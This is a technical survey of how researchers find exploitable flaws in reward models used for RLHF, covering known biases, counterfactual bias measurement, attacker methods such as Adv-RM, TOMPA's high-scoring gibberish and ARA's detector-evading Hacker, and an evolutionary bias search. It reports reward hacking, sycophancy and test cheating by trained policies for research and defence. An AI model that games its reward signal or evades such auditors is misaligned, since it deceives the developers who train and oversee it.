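# Finding unknown exploitable features in reward models

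## What a reward model is and what counts as an unknown flaw in one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People first compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns from their choices. The developer then trains a language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces human graders at this stage because human grading is slow and expensive.

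Reward models also give high scores to things that nobody wanted, and a policy can learn to produce them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company, while rewarding a "nerdy" personality, unknowingly gave higher rewards to metaphors with creatures in them, and its models began to mention goblins far more often. Researchers have named a number of these flaws and can test for them directly, but it is harder to find the ones that nobody has thought to test for.

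### Training the reward model, then the policy

The training data are comparisons. Each one holds a prompt x, a response y⁺ that an annotator preferred and a response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

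Here R(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the human choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss that Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write as

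L = −E[ log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ) ]

where E is the average over all comparisons in the dataset. A comparison that the network gets right by two points adds 0.13 to the sum behind that average. A tie adds 0.69, and a comparison it gets wrong by two points adds 2.13.

This loss falls whenever the network learns any property that separates preferred from rejected responses, including properties that only happen to accompany good answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one response had list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A network that slightly raises the score of every list will fit those data better than one that ignores lists.

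In the next stage the developer holds R fixed and trains the policy to maximise

E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the same model before this training began, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two differ in the probabilities they give to responses. The constant β sets the price of drifting. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution: the ideal policy takes each response's probability under π₀ and multiplies it by exp(R(x, y)/β), then rescales so that everything sums to one. With β at 0.5, each extra point of reward makes a response about seven times likelier relative to the others. Developers can also skip this training and use best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score.

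### How errors in the score become reward hacking

Both methods search for high scores, and a high score can come from real quality or from an error in the reward model that raises the score. The harder the search, the more of the gain comes from errors. Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns to exploit such an error during training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of how optimising against a reward model affects true quality. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose for a while and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the divergence from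 the starting model and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. It peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term "reward overoptimization" for this pattern, in which the proxy score keeps improving while actual quality stalls and then worsens.

The penalty on drift helps less than its place in the formula suggests. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, raising it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early: the policy travelled less far along the same curve. (They warned that this result might depend on their settings.)

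More human data also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) showed that in a simplified model, the achievable gain in true quality grows as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. The formula closely fit the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The safe amount of divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 units to it, whether the developer started with a thousand or a million. A developer can use curves like these to predict roughly when a policy will start to go wrong, but not which features it will go wrong on.

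### The biases that already have names

A find counts as new only against what people had reported before, and by now that is a fair amount.

The best-known flaw is length bias, where a reward model scores longer answers higher whether or not the extra words help. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on concise and padded versions of the same correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The one older model still favoured the padded versions. Several newer ones marked correct answers down for being wordy, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to counter length bias.

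*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference models favour formatting. It took responses that contained bold text, lists, emojis, links or exclamation marks, and compared each with a version that had the feature removed. Six of the seven models preferred the bold version more than 75% of the time. A small amount of training data can create such a bias. Mixing in 0.7% of comparisons that favoured lists raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows how this can affect a ranking. On a question about why leaves change colour, a popular open reward model scored a long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone" slightly higher than a correct explanation in plain prose.

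Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers also found overconfidence in the same tests. When a correct answer opened with an admission of doubt, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

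Other known flaws include sensitivity to jargon and vagueness (Bharadwaj and colleagues), to the number of paragraphs and word overlap with the prompt (Shinoda and colleagues), and to an answer's position among several options and the writing style of particular language models (Fein and colleagues). A search method that finds a preference for bold text has shown that it works, but because that preference is already known, the method has not yet found an unknown flaw.

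### Adversarial examples, biases and exploits

Researchers use the word "flaw" for different kinds of findings. An adversarial example is a single bad response with a high score. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reward model ranks one response above another that is actually better. Their attacks found that leading reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. Each such response proves that the model can err, but not how often it errs or exactly what triggered the error.

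A bias is a claim about many responses, stated in words, such as "this reward model scores a response higher when it has three spaces between words". Anyone can test such a claim on new prompts, and a developer can write training data to counter the bias.

An exploit is a flaw that a policy can use to raise its reward without giving better responses. Many adversarial examples never become exploits because ordinary training does not lead policies to them. In one experiment with a gold model, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, long enough that quality should suffer. It produced successful attacks on about 8% of the training prompts, compared with 99% for a policy trained specifically to attack the reward model.

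Conversely, a policy can start using a preference that previously caused no trouble. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model. Without a length penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and accuracy did not change. When they added the penalty, the responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also grew overconfident and did worse on open-ended factual questions. They also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of audit responses can distinguish a bias that a developer has removed from one that has moved to another feature. Biases measured on stored text are therefore an unreliable guide to what a policy will do, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend examining the responses that optimisation produces.

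### Measuring a bias with counterfactual pairs

This report takes its definition of bias from *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), which builds an evolutionary search around it. The definition uses two numbers calculated from counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature A. A language model makes each pair by rewriting a sampled response with as few changes as it can.

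R(A) is the average, over prompts and pairs, of the reward for the version with A minus the reward for the version without it.

J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half. The judge is a person or a strong language model, whose preferences are used as a proxy for true quality.

Feature A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. In other words, the reward model favours the feature and the judge does not. Take four pairs:

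| Pair | Reward with A minus reward without A | Version the judge prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | without A |
| 2 | +0.3 | without A |
| 3 | +0.6 | without A |
| 4 | −0.2 | with A |

The differences average +0.4, so R(A) = 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.4 corresponds to a preference of about 60% for the version with the feature. The judge picks that version one time in four, so J(A) = 0.25, and A meets the definition.

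A third figure from the same four pairs is the share in which the reward model scores the version with A higher, which is 75%. Bharadwaj and colleagues report this kind of figure, which they call skew, and 75% sounds much worse than 60%. Raw values of R(A) are also hard to compare across reward models, because doubling every score in a model doubles R(A) without changing any ranking. Four pairs are also far too few, since the average here is only about 1.7 standard errors above zero, which could easily happen by chance.

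An obvious alternative is to collect ordinary responses, without rewriting any, and compare the average score of those that have the feature with the average of those that lack it. Wang and colleagues describe this method in an appendix but decided against it because a rare feature may hardly ever appear in a sample. The comparison also doesn't separate the feature's effect from the effects of other qualities that tend to accompany it. For example, responses with lists may score higher because careful answers tend to contain lists.

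### How far a search can do without hypotheses

The tests of Fein and colleagues start with a named feature and measure it. Searches for unknown flaws only partly remove the need to specify what to look for, because each search still relies on prompts, a range of candidates and a judge chosen in advance.

Wang and colleagues did not limit in advance what a bias could be about, but they wrote the 20 prompt topics by hand, drew responses from six open models, steered the search away from features that would need major rewriting and used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge. They also reversed the rewards shown to the model that proposes candidate biases, so that the best-scoring responses appeared to be the worst, and asked it what the apparently poor responses had in common, to direct it towards unattractive features. They did not tell it that the task concerned reward models,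 in case it repeated biases described in its training data.

Bukharin and colleagues' attacker looks for responses that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. It needs no descriptions in words. It gets little reward for exploiting a flaw that both models share, so it will tend to miss errors that reward models have in common.

### Five questions for any reported find

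1. Is the effect causal? A language model told to add jargon may tidy the grammar as well, and the reward model may be responding to the grammar. Bharadwaj and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice, once to add the feature and once more to take it out, and then comparing the two rewritten versions, so that both bear the marks of the rewriter. Wang and colleagues use rewriters from three companies and look for agreement between them. They concede that neither this nor their other checks can guarantee a clean separation.

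2. Do people dislike the feature? Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature and found that reward models went against the majority in 39.4% of cases. For lists and similar structure the figure was only about 15%, so most of that preference is one that people share. A language model is a risky substitute for the voters. The language models they tested as judges chose sycophantic versions roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. With one of those as the judge, J(A) would come out well above 0.5 and sycophancy would not count as a bias at all.

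3. Does it hold across prompts? Wang and colleagues found that one leading reward model strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions and showed no such preference over a broad mixture of 512 prompts. A narrow bias can be perfectly real, but the report of it has to say where it applies.

4. Was it unreported before? Wording makes this hard to settle. The same search found that the reward model favoured unsourced quotations from named officials in answers about events that never happened. That exact description may well be new. When Wang and colleagues followed it up, they found a general preference for invented detail, and they connected it to earlier work in which RLHF had made language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

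5. Would a policy learn it? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact answer for the ideal policy. For a given prompt, the share of responses with the feature changes by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z. Here p is the share before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(R/β) over responses with and without the feature, and Z is the average over all responses. The reward gap sets the direction, but a feature that the starting model never shows has p = 0 and stays at zero.

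Suppose a feature is worth 0.4 points, responses with and without it are otherwise alike, and β is 0.1. If 30% of the starting model's responses have the feature, 96% of the ideal policy's responses will have it. If one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses has it, about 0.5% of the ideal policy's will. Real training favours rare features even less, because the usual algorithms learn from responses the policy itself has written, and a policy gets no reward for text it never produces.

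Sycophancy appears often enough in ordinary responses for optimisation to amplify it. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling chose more sycophantic answers as n increased, while on the rest it chose less sycophantic ones. Triple spacing, by contrast, appeared in 0.0% of the ordinary responses that Wang and colleagues checked, although their reward model favoured it on many kinds of prompt. They accept that a policy might never learn some of the biases they report, but argue for recording them anyway because it is hard to predict which ones will surface during training.

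## Training a policy to attack the reward model

Ordinary training already searches for flaws in the reward model, since it rewards the policy for responses that the model scores too highly. A developer can therefore look for unknown exploits by training a policy for too long and reading what it writes. Bukharin and colleagues used this as a baseline, and their over-trained policy fooled the reward model on only about 8% of prompts. Many of its responses were still good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

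Training a policy only to maximise the reward model's score finds few exploits, because good writing also scores highly and the policy has little reason to abandon it. An attacking policy needs a reward that specifically favours bad responses, so the researcher has to supply a separate signal that a response is bad. Adv-RM, developed by Bukharin and colleagues, gets this signal from a second reward model.

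### The attacker's reward in Adv-RM

Call the target R₁ and the second reward model R₂. The researchers rescale both so that scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker is a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they train by reinforcement learning on ordinary prompts. Each response y to a prompt x earns

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

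T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12, depending on tuning. C is a penalty meant to make any response below the threshold worth less than any response above it. (The paper's appendix gives C as −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the intended value is presumably 25.)

With λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, a response that R₁ scores at 1.5 and R₂ scores at −2 gives the attacker a reward of 1.5 + 20 = 21.5. If both score it at 1, the reward is 1 − 10 = −9, so the attacker learns to avoid responses that both models score highly. If R₁ gives −0.5 and R₂ gives −3, the first line of the formula would give 29.5, more than the successful attack, but R₁'s score is below the threshold, so the reward is −25.5. Without a threshold, the attacker could get a high reward by writing text that both models score low.

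The large weight on R₂ discourages the policy from producing good answers that the two reward models merely score differently. If R₂ scores a good answer at 1 and the other model scores it at 4, equal weights would give a reward of 3, almost as much as the 3.5 for the successful attack above. With λ at 10, the reward is −6.

After training, Bukharin and colleagues keep the responses that pass the threshold and have an R₁ − λR₂ value at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses (a z-score of 1.96). If the starting model's values follow a normal distribution, about one in 40 of its responses would reach that z-score.

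With λ at 10, this filter depends almost entirely on R₂, although the researchers describe it as a test for disagreement. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.8 on ordinary responses, R₁ − 10R₂ has a standard deviation of about 9.2, and the cut-off is about 18. A response passes if its R₁ score is above average and its R₂ score is nearly two standard deviations below average. The search is therefore limited by how well R₂ identifies bad responses.

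Bukharin and colleagues used a gold reward model to check whether disagreement between two reward models indicates a low-quality response. Among the starting model's responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05). Among the attacker's responses, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning of low quality only when it is large.

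### Success rates and the judges behind them

In the tests with the gold model, the researchers first counted an attack as successful if the target ranked it above an ordinary response and the gold model ranked it below. Because this can happen by chance when two responses are about equally good, they added a stricter test, in which the target's score had to be above average and the gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM passed the strict test on 93% of training prompts and on all the held-out ones, with four attempts per prompt. Plain over-optimisation passed on 2.9% and 1.3%, respectively. Textfooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, never passed.

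The ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, fit the arithmetic above. Strict success fell from 93% to 73% without the final filter, to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark. Four people rated 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced which response, and they could rate two responses as equal. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, compared pairs of responses to 128 prompts. They judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if they chose the same response both times. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

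| Reward model attacked | Method | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| | Over-optimisation | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Llama-Nemotron-70B | Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| | Over-optimisation | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Nemotron-340B | Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |
| | Over-optimisation | 18 | 23 | 19 |

The human samples are small, and 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%. The human raters also counted plain over-optimisation as successful about one time in five, so Adv-RM's advantage in the human evaluation is four- or fivefold. That is much smaller than its advantage in the strict test with the gold model, but still far too large to be chance.

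Llama 405B put the attack's success rate against Llama-Nemotron-70B at 24%, while people put it at 83%. Relying on Llama 405B alone would have led to the conclusion that this attack mostly failed. The judge was not strict in general, since it counted slightly more successes than people did on Nemotron-340B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that text which fools a reward model may also fool a language-model judge. The fact that this judge and target both belong to the Llama family may also matter, although the paper does not test that.

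### Reading a flaw off the examples

Adv-RM outputs responses, which Bukharin and colleagues read to identify one flaw in each reward model. Skywork-Gemma-27B gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron-70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-340B to responses with no punctuation.

The name given to each flaw is a hypothesis about what the examples have in common, and the success rates measure the attacks, not that hypothesis. People agreed that 79% of the attacks on Nemotron-340B were worse than the responses they beat, but that does not mean that deleting the punctuation from an ordinary answer raises its score 79% of the time, or at all. Text without punctuation may also lack capitals and sentence breaks, and the attacker may have changed the wording too. To establish a bias, someone would have to make counterfactual pairs that differ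 only in punctuation and measure R(A) and J(A) on them. Bukharin and colleagues report no such test. Some later methods avoid this step because they return biases already stated in words.

The attacks also seem specific to each target. Attacks on the Skywork model showed some weak transfer, but attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. A developer with a new reward model would therefore have to run the search again.

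It is also unclear how many flaws a single run can find. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever earns the most reward, so an attacker that has found one successful pattern gains little by looking for another. Adv-RM's reward does not encourage variety. One named flaw per model is a poor basis for estimating recall, the share of a model's flaws that a method finds.

### Repairing the reward model with the attacks

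If the attacks expose real errors, training the reward model on them should help. Bukharin and colleagues paired each attack, as the rejected answer, with an above-average response from the starting model as the preferred answer, which required no human labels. They added about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. The attacks stopped working after two rounds.

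The researchers repaired 8-billion-parameter reward models they had trained themselves, not the three leading models in the table. Policies trained against the repaired versions kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. But their best quality was only slightly higher, and the whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training.

Policies did best when the reward model was trained on about 1,000 attacks, and adding more made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues attributed the decline to overfitting, because the attacks were not very diverse.

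The longer training runs are the best, though indirect, evidence that Adv-RM finds errors an ordinary policy would also exploit. RRM, a rival method that uses no attacker, trains the reward model to reject responses written for other prompts. It was also a strong defence, though policies trained with it were less stable. Part of Adv-RM's benefit may therefore come from training the reward model on strange text of any sort. Later attacks on the repaired model failed, but this is weak evidence that the model is sound, since a different search might still succeed.

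### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Adv-RM's attacker writes in natural language, which limits the inputs it can search. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit with a method called TOMPA. TOMPA also trains its attacker with reinforcement learning, but a fixed step scrambles the attacker's output before the reward model scores it, so the reward model receives text that is not language. The method needs no second reward model, because anyone can see that the text is worthless, and the training used no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

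The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Before training, the scrambled text scored −18.15 on average. After training, it averaged +43.78, compared with +17.48 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. All 800 test responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A second reward model, built on Qwen, also scored the scrambled text well above GPT-5's answers.

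Strings of random tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) scored −3.42 on average and never scored higher than GPT-5. So the reward model gives high scores to particular patterns that the policy found during training, not to nonsense in general.

Those patterns are hard to put into words. The texts repeat many fragments, but repetition alone does not seem to explain their high scores. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut one set of responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score dropped from above 30 to about 7, although most of the repetition remained. Any other flaw that a person names after looking at a few examples may also fail to explain the scores.

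### Would ordinary training ever produce such text?

Normal training starts the policy from a model that writes fluent language and penalizes it for drifting away from that model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) calculated how large that penalty would be in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They searched directly for token strings that an older open reward model scored highly, then calculated how likely Llama 2-chat was to write the highest-scoring one. The log-probability was about −1,340, or roughly one chance in 10⁵⁸².

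A policy that used this string in 1% of its responses would raise its average reward by about 0.026 points and its KL divergence by 13.35 nats (the natural-logarithm unit). Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses would add the same divergence, by the usual formula for best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, but would raise the reward far more.

TOMPA's gibberish earns much more than that string did, so the price has to be set against a larger gain. TOMPA's lead over GPT-5 was about 26 points. By the ideal policy's factor of exp(R/β), with β at 0.1, a lead of that size multiplies a response's relative probability by e²⁶³, which is nowhere near enough to offset a starting probability of e⁻¹³⁴⁰. With β below about 0.02 it would be enough, and in theory the ideal policy would write almost nothing else. (The two figures come from different models, and TOMPA's responses can be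 much longer than the string, so this is only a rough guide.)

Even with no penalty, an ordinary policy would have to write the gibberish before it could be rewarded for it, and at these odds it never would. TOMPA avoids this problem because its scrambling step turns every response into gibberish from the start. Its success shows that the reward model has an enormous error, but not that an ordinary policy could find it.

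However, Kwa and colleagues proved that the drift penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not exponentially rare in the starting model's own writing. A policy can then produce the extreme cases just often enough to earn an arbitrarily high average reward, with almost no measurable drift and no gain in real quality. When they scored 16,000 ordinary samples from a Llama model, the rewards looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, but they warn that later reward models may differ. TOMPA's results don't show whether the errors are heavy-tailed, because the theorem concerns how often the starting model itself writes responses with extreme scores.

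The flaws that Adv-RM exposed look easier to reach. Language models sometimes repeat a prompt, and casual text often lacks punctuation, so a policy could plausibly find either flaw during training. Bukharin and colleagues do not report how often their starting model repeated prompts or left out punctuation. Their over-optimised policies mostly shifted towards heavier formatting.

Reward models also have to score text from sources other than policies. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) agree that a policy will not learn odd artefacts that its starting model never writes, but they point out that developers also use reward models to rank content, which other people may have altered.

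### REFORM: steering each word with the reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, searches for errors by steering a language model's choice of tokens as it writes, without training an attacker by reinforcement learning. At each step, it takes the five most likely next tokens, uses the reward model to score the response so far with each one added, and picks the one that pushes the score in the wrong direction. A second term in the selection rule keeps the text fluent.

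To find good responses with low scores, REFORM starts with a model trained on the human preferences and steers it towards low scores. To find bad responses with high scores, it starts with a model trained on the same preferences with the labels swapped and steers it towards high scores. REFORM treats a response as good or bad based on which model wrote it, so it does not need to look for disagreement with a second reward model. The method does not check whether the response is actually good or bad. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged that separately when the method was evaluated.

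Experiments on two datasets about harmful requests, with reward models based on Mistral 7B, compared REFORM with random edits and with prompting a language model to vary named attributes of a response. REFORM was clearly better at finding good responses that the reward model scored too low. For bad responses with high scores, it was only about as effective as the simpler methods, and its coverage dropped. Considering more than five tokens per step raised the coverage but made the text harder to read. The weak result on bad responses is a serious limitation for finding exploits, because a policy exploits bad responses with high scores. Good responses with low scores distort training in another way, by discouraging something useful.

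Some of the reported errors are also debatable. In one prompt, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The preferred answer in the dataset suggests glitter, and the rejected one suggests dirt and something that might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM produced a rambling, misspelt refusal. The reward model scored it at −3.56, compared with 0.73 for the rejected answer. The refusal is harmless, but many people would not call it a good response.

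To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang made variants of the 5% of training pairs that it already ranked most confidently, because they expected such pairs to influence it most. The variants added about 10% to the training data. The retrained reward models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspellings, but slightly less robust to capitalised words. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell a little, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Retraining from scratch was necessary. When they instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new examples, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

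Like Adv-RM, REFORM finds failures but doesn't explain them. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge this, and say that someone would have to analyse the collected responses to learn which attributes matter.

### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM doesn't reward its attacker for finding errors that R₁ and R₂ share, so it can miss them. REFORM avoids this limitation, which matters more the more often reward models make the same mistakes.

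Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provide evidence on both sides. For each of three tasks, they trained 25 reward models of the same size on the same data, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On new responses, however, two models pretrained with different seeds usually disagreed about which of 16 responses was best, and the disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of them. This supports the idea behind Adv-RM, that unfamiliar text makes reward models disagree.

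But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that persisted when they combined five reward models into one. In a chat task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data were lists. After training, about half of the policy's responses were lists, both with the combined reward and with three of its five member models. In one summarisation task, the summaries and the passages they copied from the source both doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. An attacker rewarded for disagreement between two such models would have little reason to produce responses with these features.

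Adding more reward models of the same sort would not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose two models score an answer 1.2 and 1.0. Its true quality could be 1, with errors of 0.2 and 0, or −1, with errors of 2.2 and 2. The scores are the same either way, so nothing calculated from them, including the models' disagreement, can distinguish a good answer from a bad one that both models score too highly.

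Averaging reduces only the errors that the models do not share. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that training a policy against a growing set of reward models approaches the ideal result if the models are unbiased, but not if they "herd toward the same flawed preferences".

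*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later measured what remains exploitable after a repair with Adv-RM. Its method, ARA, trains an attacker called the Hacker against a detector called the Auditor. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus a bonus for escaping detection, minus a penalty for drift that keeps its text plausible. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input, and the developer later uses it to reduce the reward for suspicious responses while a policy trains. The table compares ARA with Adv-RM on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

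| Behaviour | Before training | Ordinary training | Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues say that disagreement between reward models is ineffective against sycophancy and cheating on tests, because both models learned the same biases from the same data. But in their results, Adv-RM's repair undid about 60% of the rise in sycophancy and nearly 40% of the rise in cheating. The remaining rise is consistent with shared errors but does not prove them, since an incomplete repair would look the same. A better attacker is also not the main reason ARA outperforms Adv-RM. When the researchers used the Hacker's responses only to retrain the reward model, sycophancy was 43.1%, just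 4.5 points below Adv-RM's figure.

Beigi and colleagues chose all three behaviours in advance as known flaws, so the comparison is weak evidence about finding unknown ones. However, the sycophancy rate of a Hacker trained only to cheat on coding tests also rose, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded it for sycophancy. An attacker may therefore find flaws it wasn't trained to exploit, but someone still has to think of measuring them.

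Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that a search needs an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or tasks with checkable answers, to catch errors that the reward models share. Bukharin and colleagues used human raters, but only to grade attacks that the second reward model had helped select, so the raters would never have seen a response that fooled both models.

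## Language models that propose biases and test them

A trained attacker produces bad responses with high scores, and a person then has to work out what those responses have in common. Language models can also do this analysis. One model reads scored responses and suggests what the high-scoring ones share, and another rewrites new responses to test the suggestion. The result is a statement about the reward model, such as "it favours answers that claim to learn from every conversation".

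### How the evolutionary search works

Wang and colleagues search for biases using only the reward model's scores. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which look for interpretable units inside a network, but had less success. The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as medical questions or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. For each topic, one language model generates concrete situations and another writes several user prompts for each situation. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.

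Next, a language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and lists features that distinguish the high-scoring answers. Over many prompts, this gives roughly 250 candidate features. Many are near-duplicates, so a language model groups those with the same meaning and keeps one from each group. The target size for the search's starting population is 64.

The candidates then go through five rounds of testing. In the first round, GPT-5-mini rewrites responses to 16 prompts so that they show a given feature, and the reward model scores each response with and without it. The average difference in reward is R(A). The search drops up to 40% of the candidates, starting with the lowest R(A), but never drops one with a positive R(A). A feature that lowers the reward can still pass this filter if enough other candidates do worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the pairs for the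 remaining candidates to give J(A), the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the feature, and the search drops up to 30% of these candidates, starting with the highest J(A). Measuring J(A) second saves money because calls to Claude were the main expense.

Of the remaining candidates, the search keeps the 16 nearest the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate has both a higher R(A) and a lower J(A). Suppose jargon has an R(A) of 0.9 and a J(A) of 0.22, flattery has 0.4 and 0.03, and emojis have 0.3 and 0.25. Emojis are off the frontier because jargon has a higher R(A) and a lower J(A). Jargon and flattery are both on it, since jargon earns more reward but the judge rates flattery lower. Using the frontier avoids having to decide how much reward a given drop in J(A) is worth.

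A language model then writes four variations on each of the 16 survivors. The survivors stay in the pool, so up to 80 candidates enter the next round, which uses a new sample of 32 prompts. After the fifth round, the search keeps ten candidates.

These finalists are tested on held-out prompts, with GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters. A finalist passes if it meets the definition of a bias and its results for R(A) and J(A) are both statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. Without the correction, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time, even if none of the features had an effect.

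### Ten confirmed biases in Skywork-V2-8B

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. Seventeen candidates, from seven of the 20 topics, passed validation and a manual check in which the researchers removed duplicates and features they did not consider undesirable.

They then tested all 17 on prompts that no earlier stage had used, under a stricter rule. For each candidate, they took the median of the three rewriters' p-values, doubled it, multiplied it by 17 and required the result to be below 0.01, so the median had to be below about 0.0003 for both the reward model and the judge. This rule accepts a bias that appears with two of the three rewriters, in case the third made a mistake. Ten candidates passed. The table gives the average reward difference with each rewriter, and J(A) averaged over the three.

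| Topic of the prompts | Feature | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 | 0.13 |
| The model's consciousness | Technical terms explained in brackets | +2.16 | +1.47 | +1.54 | 0.34 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.84 | +0.95 | +0.57 | 0.12 |
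| Political opinions | Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | +1.16 | +1.33 | +1.32 | 0.39 |
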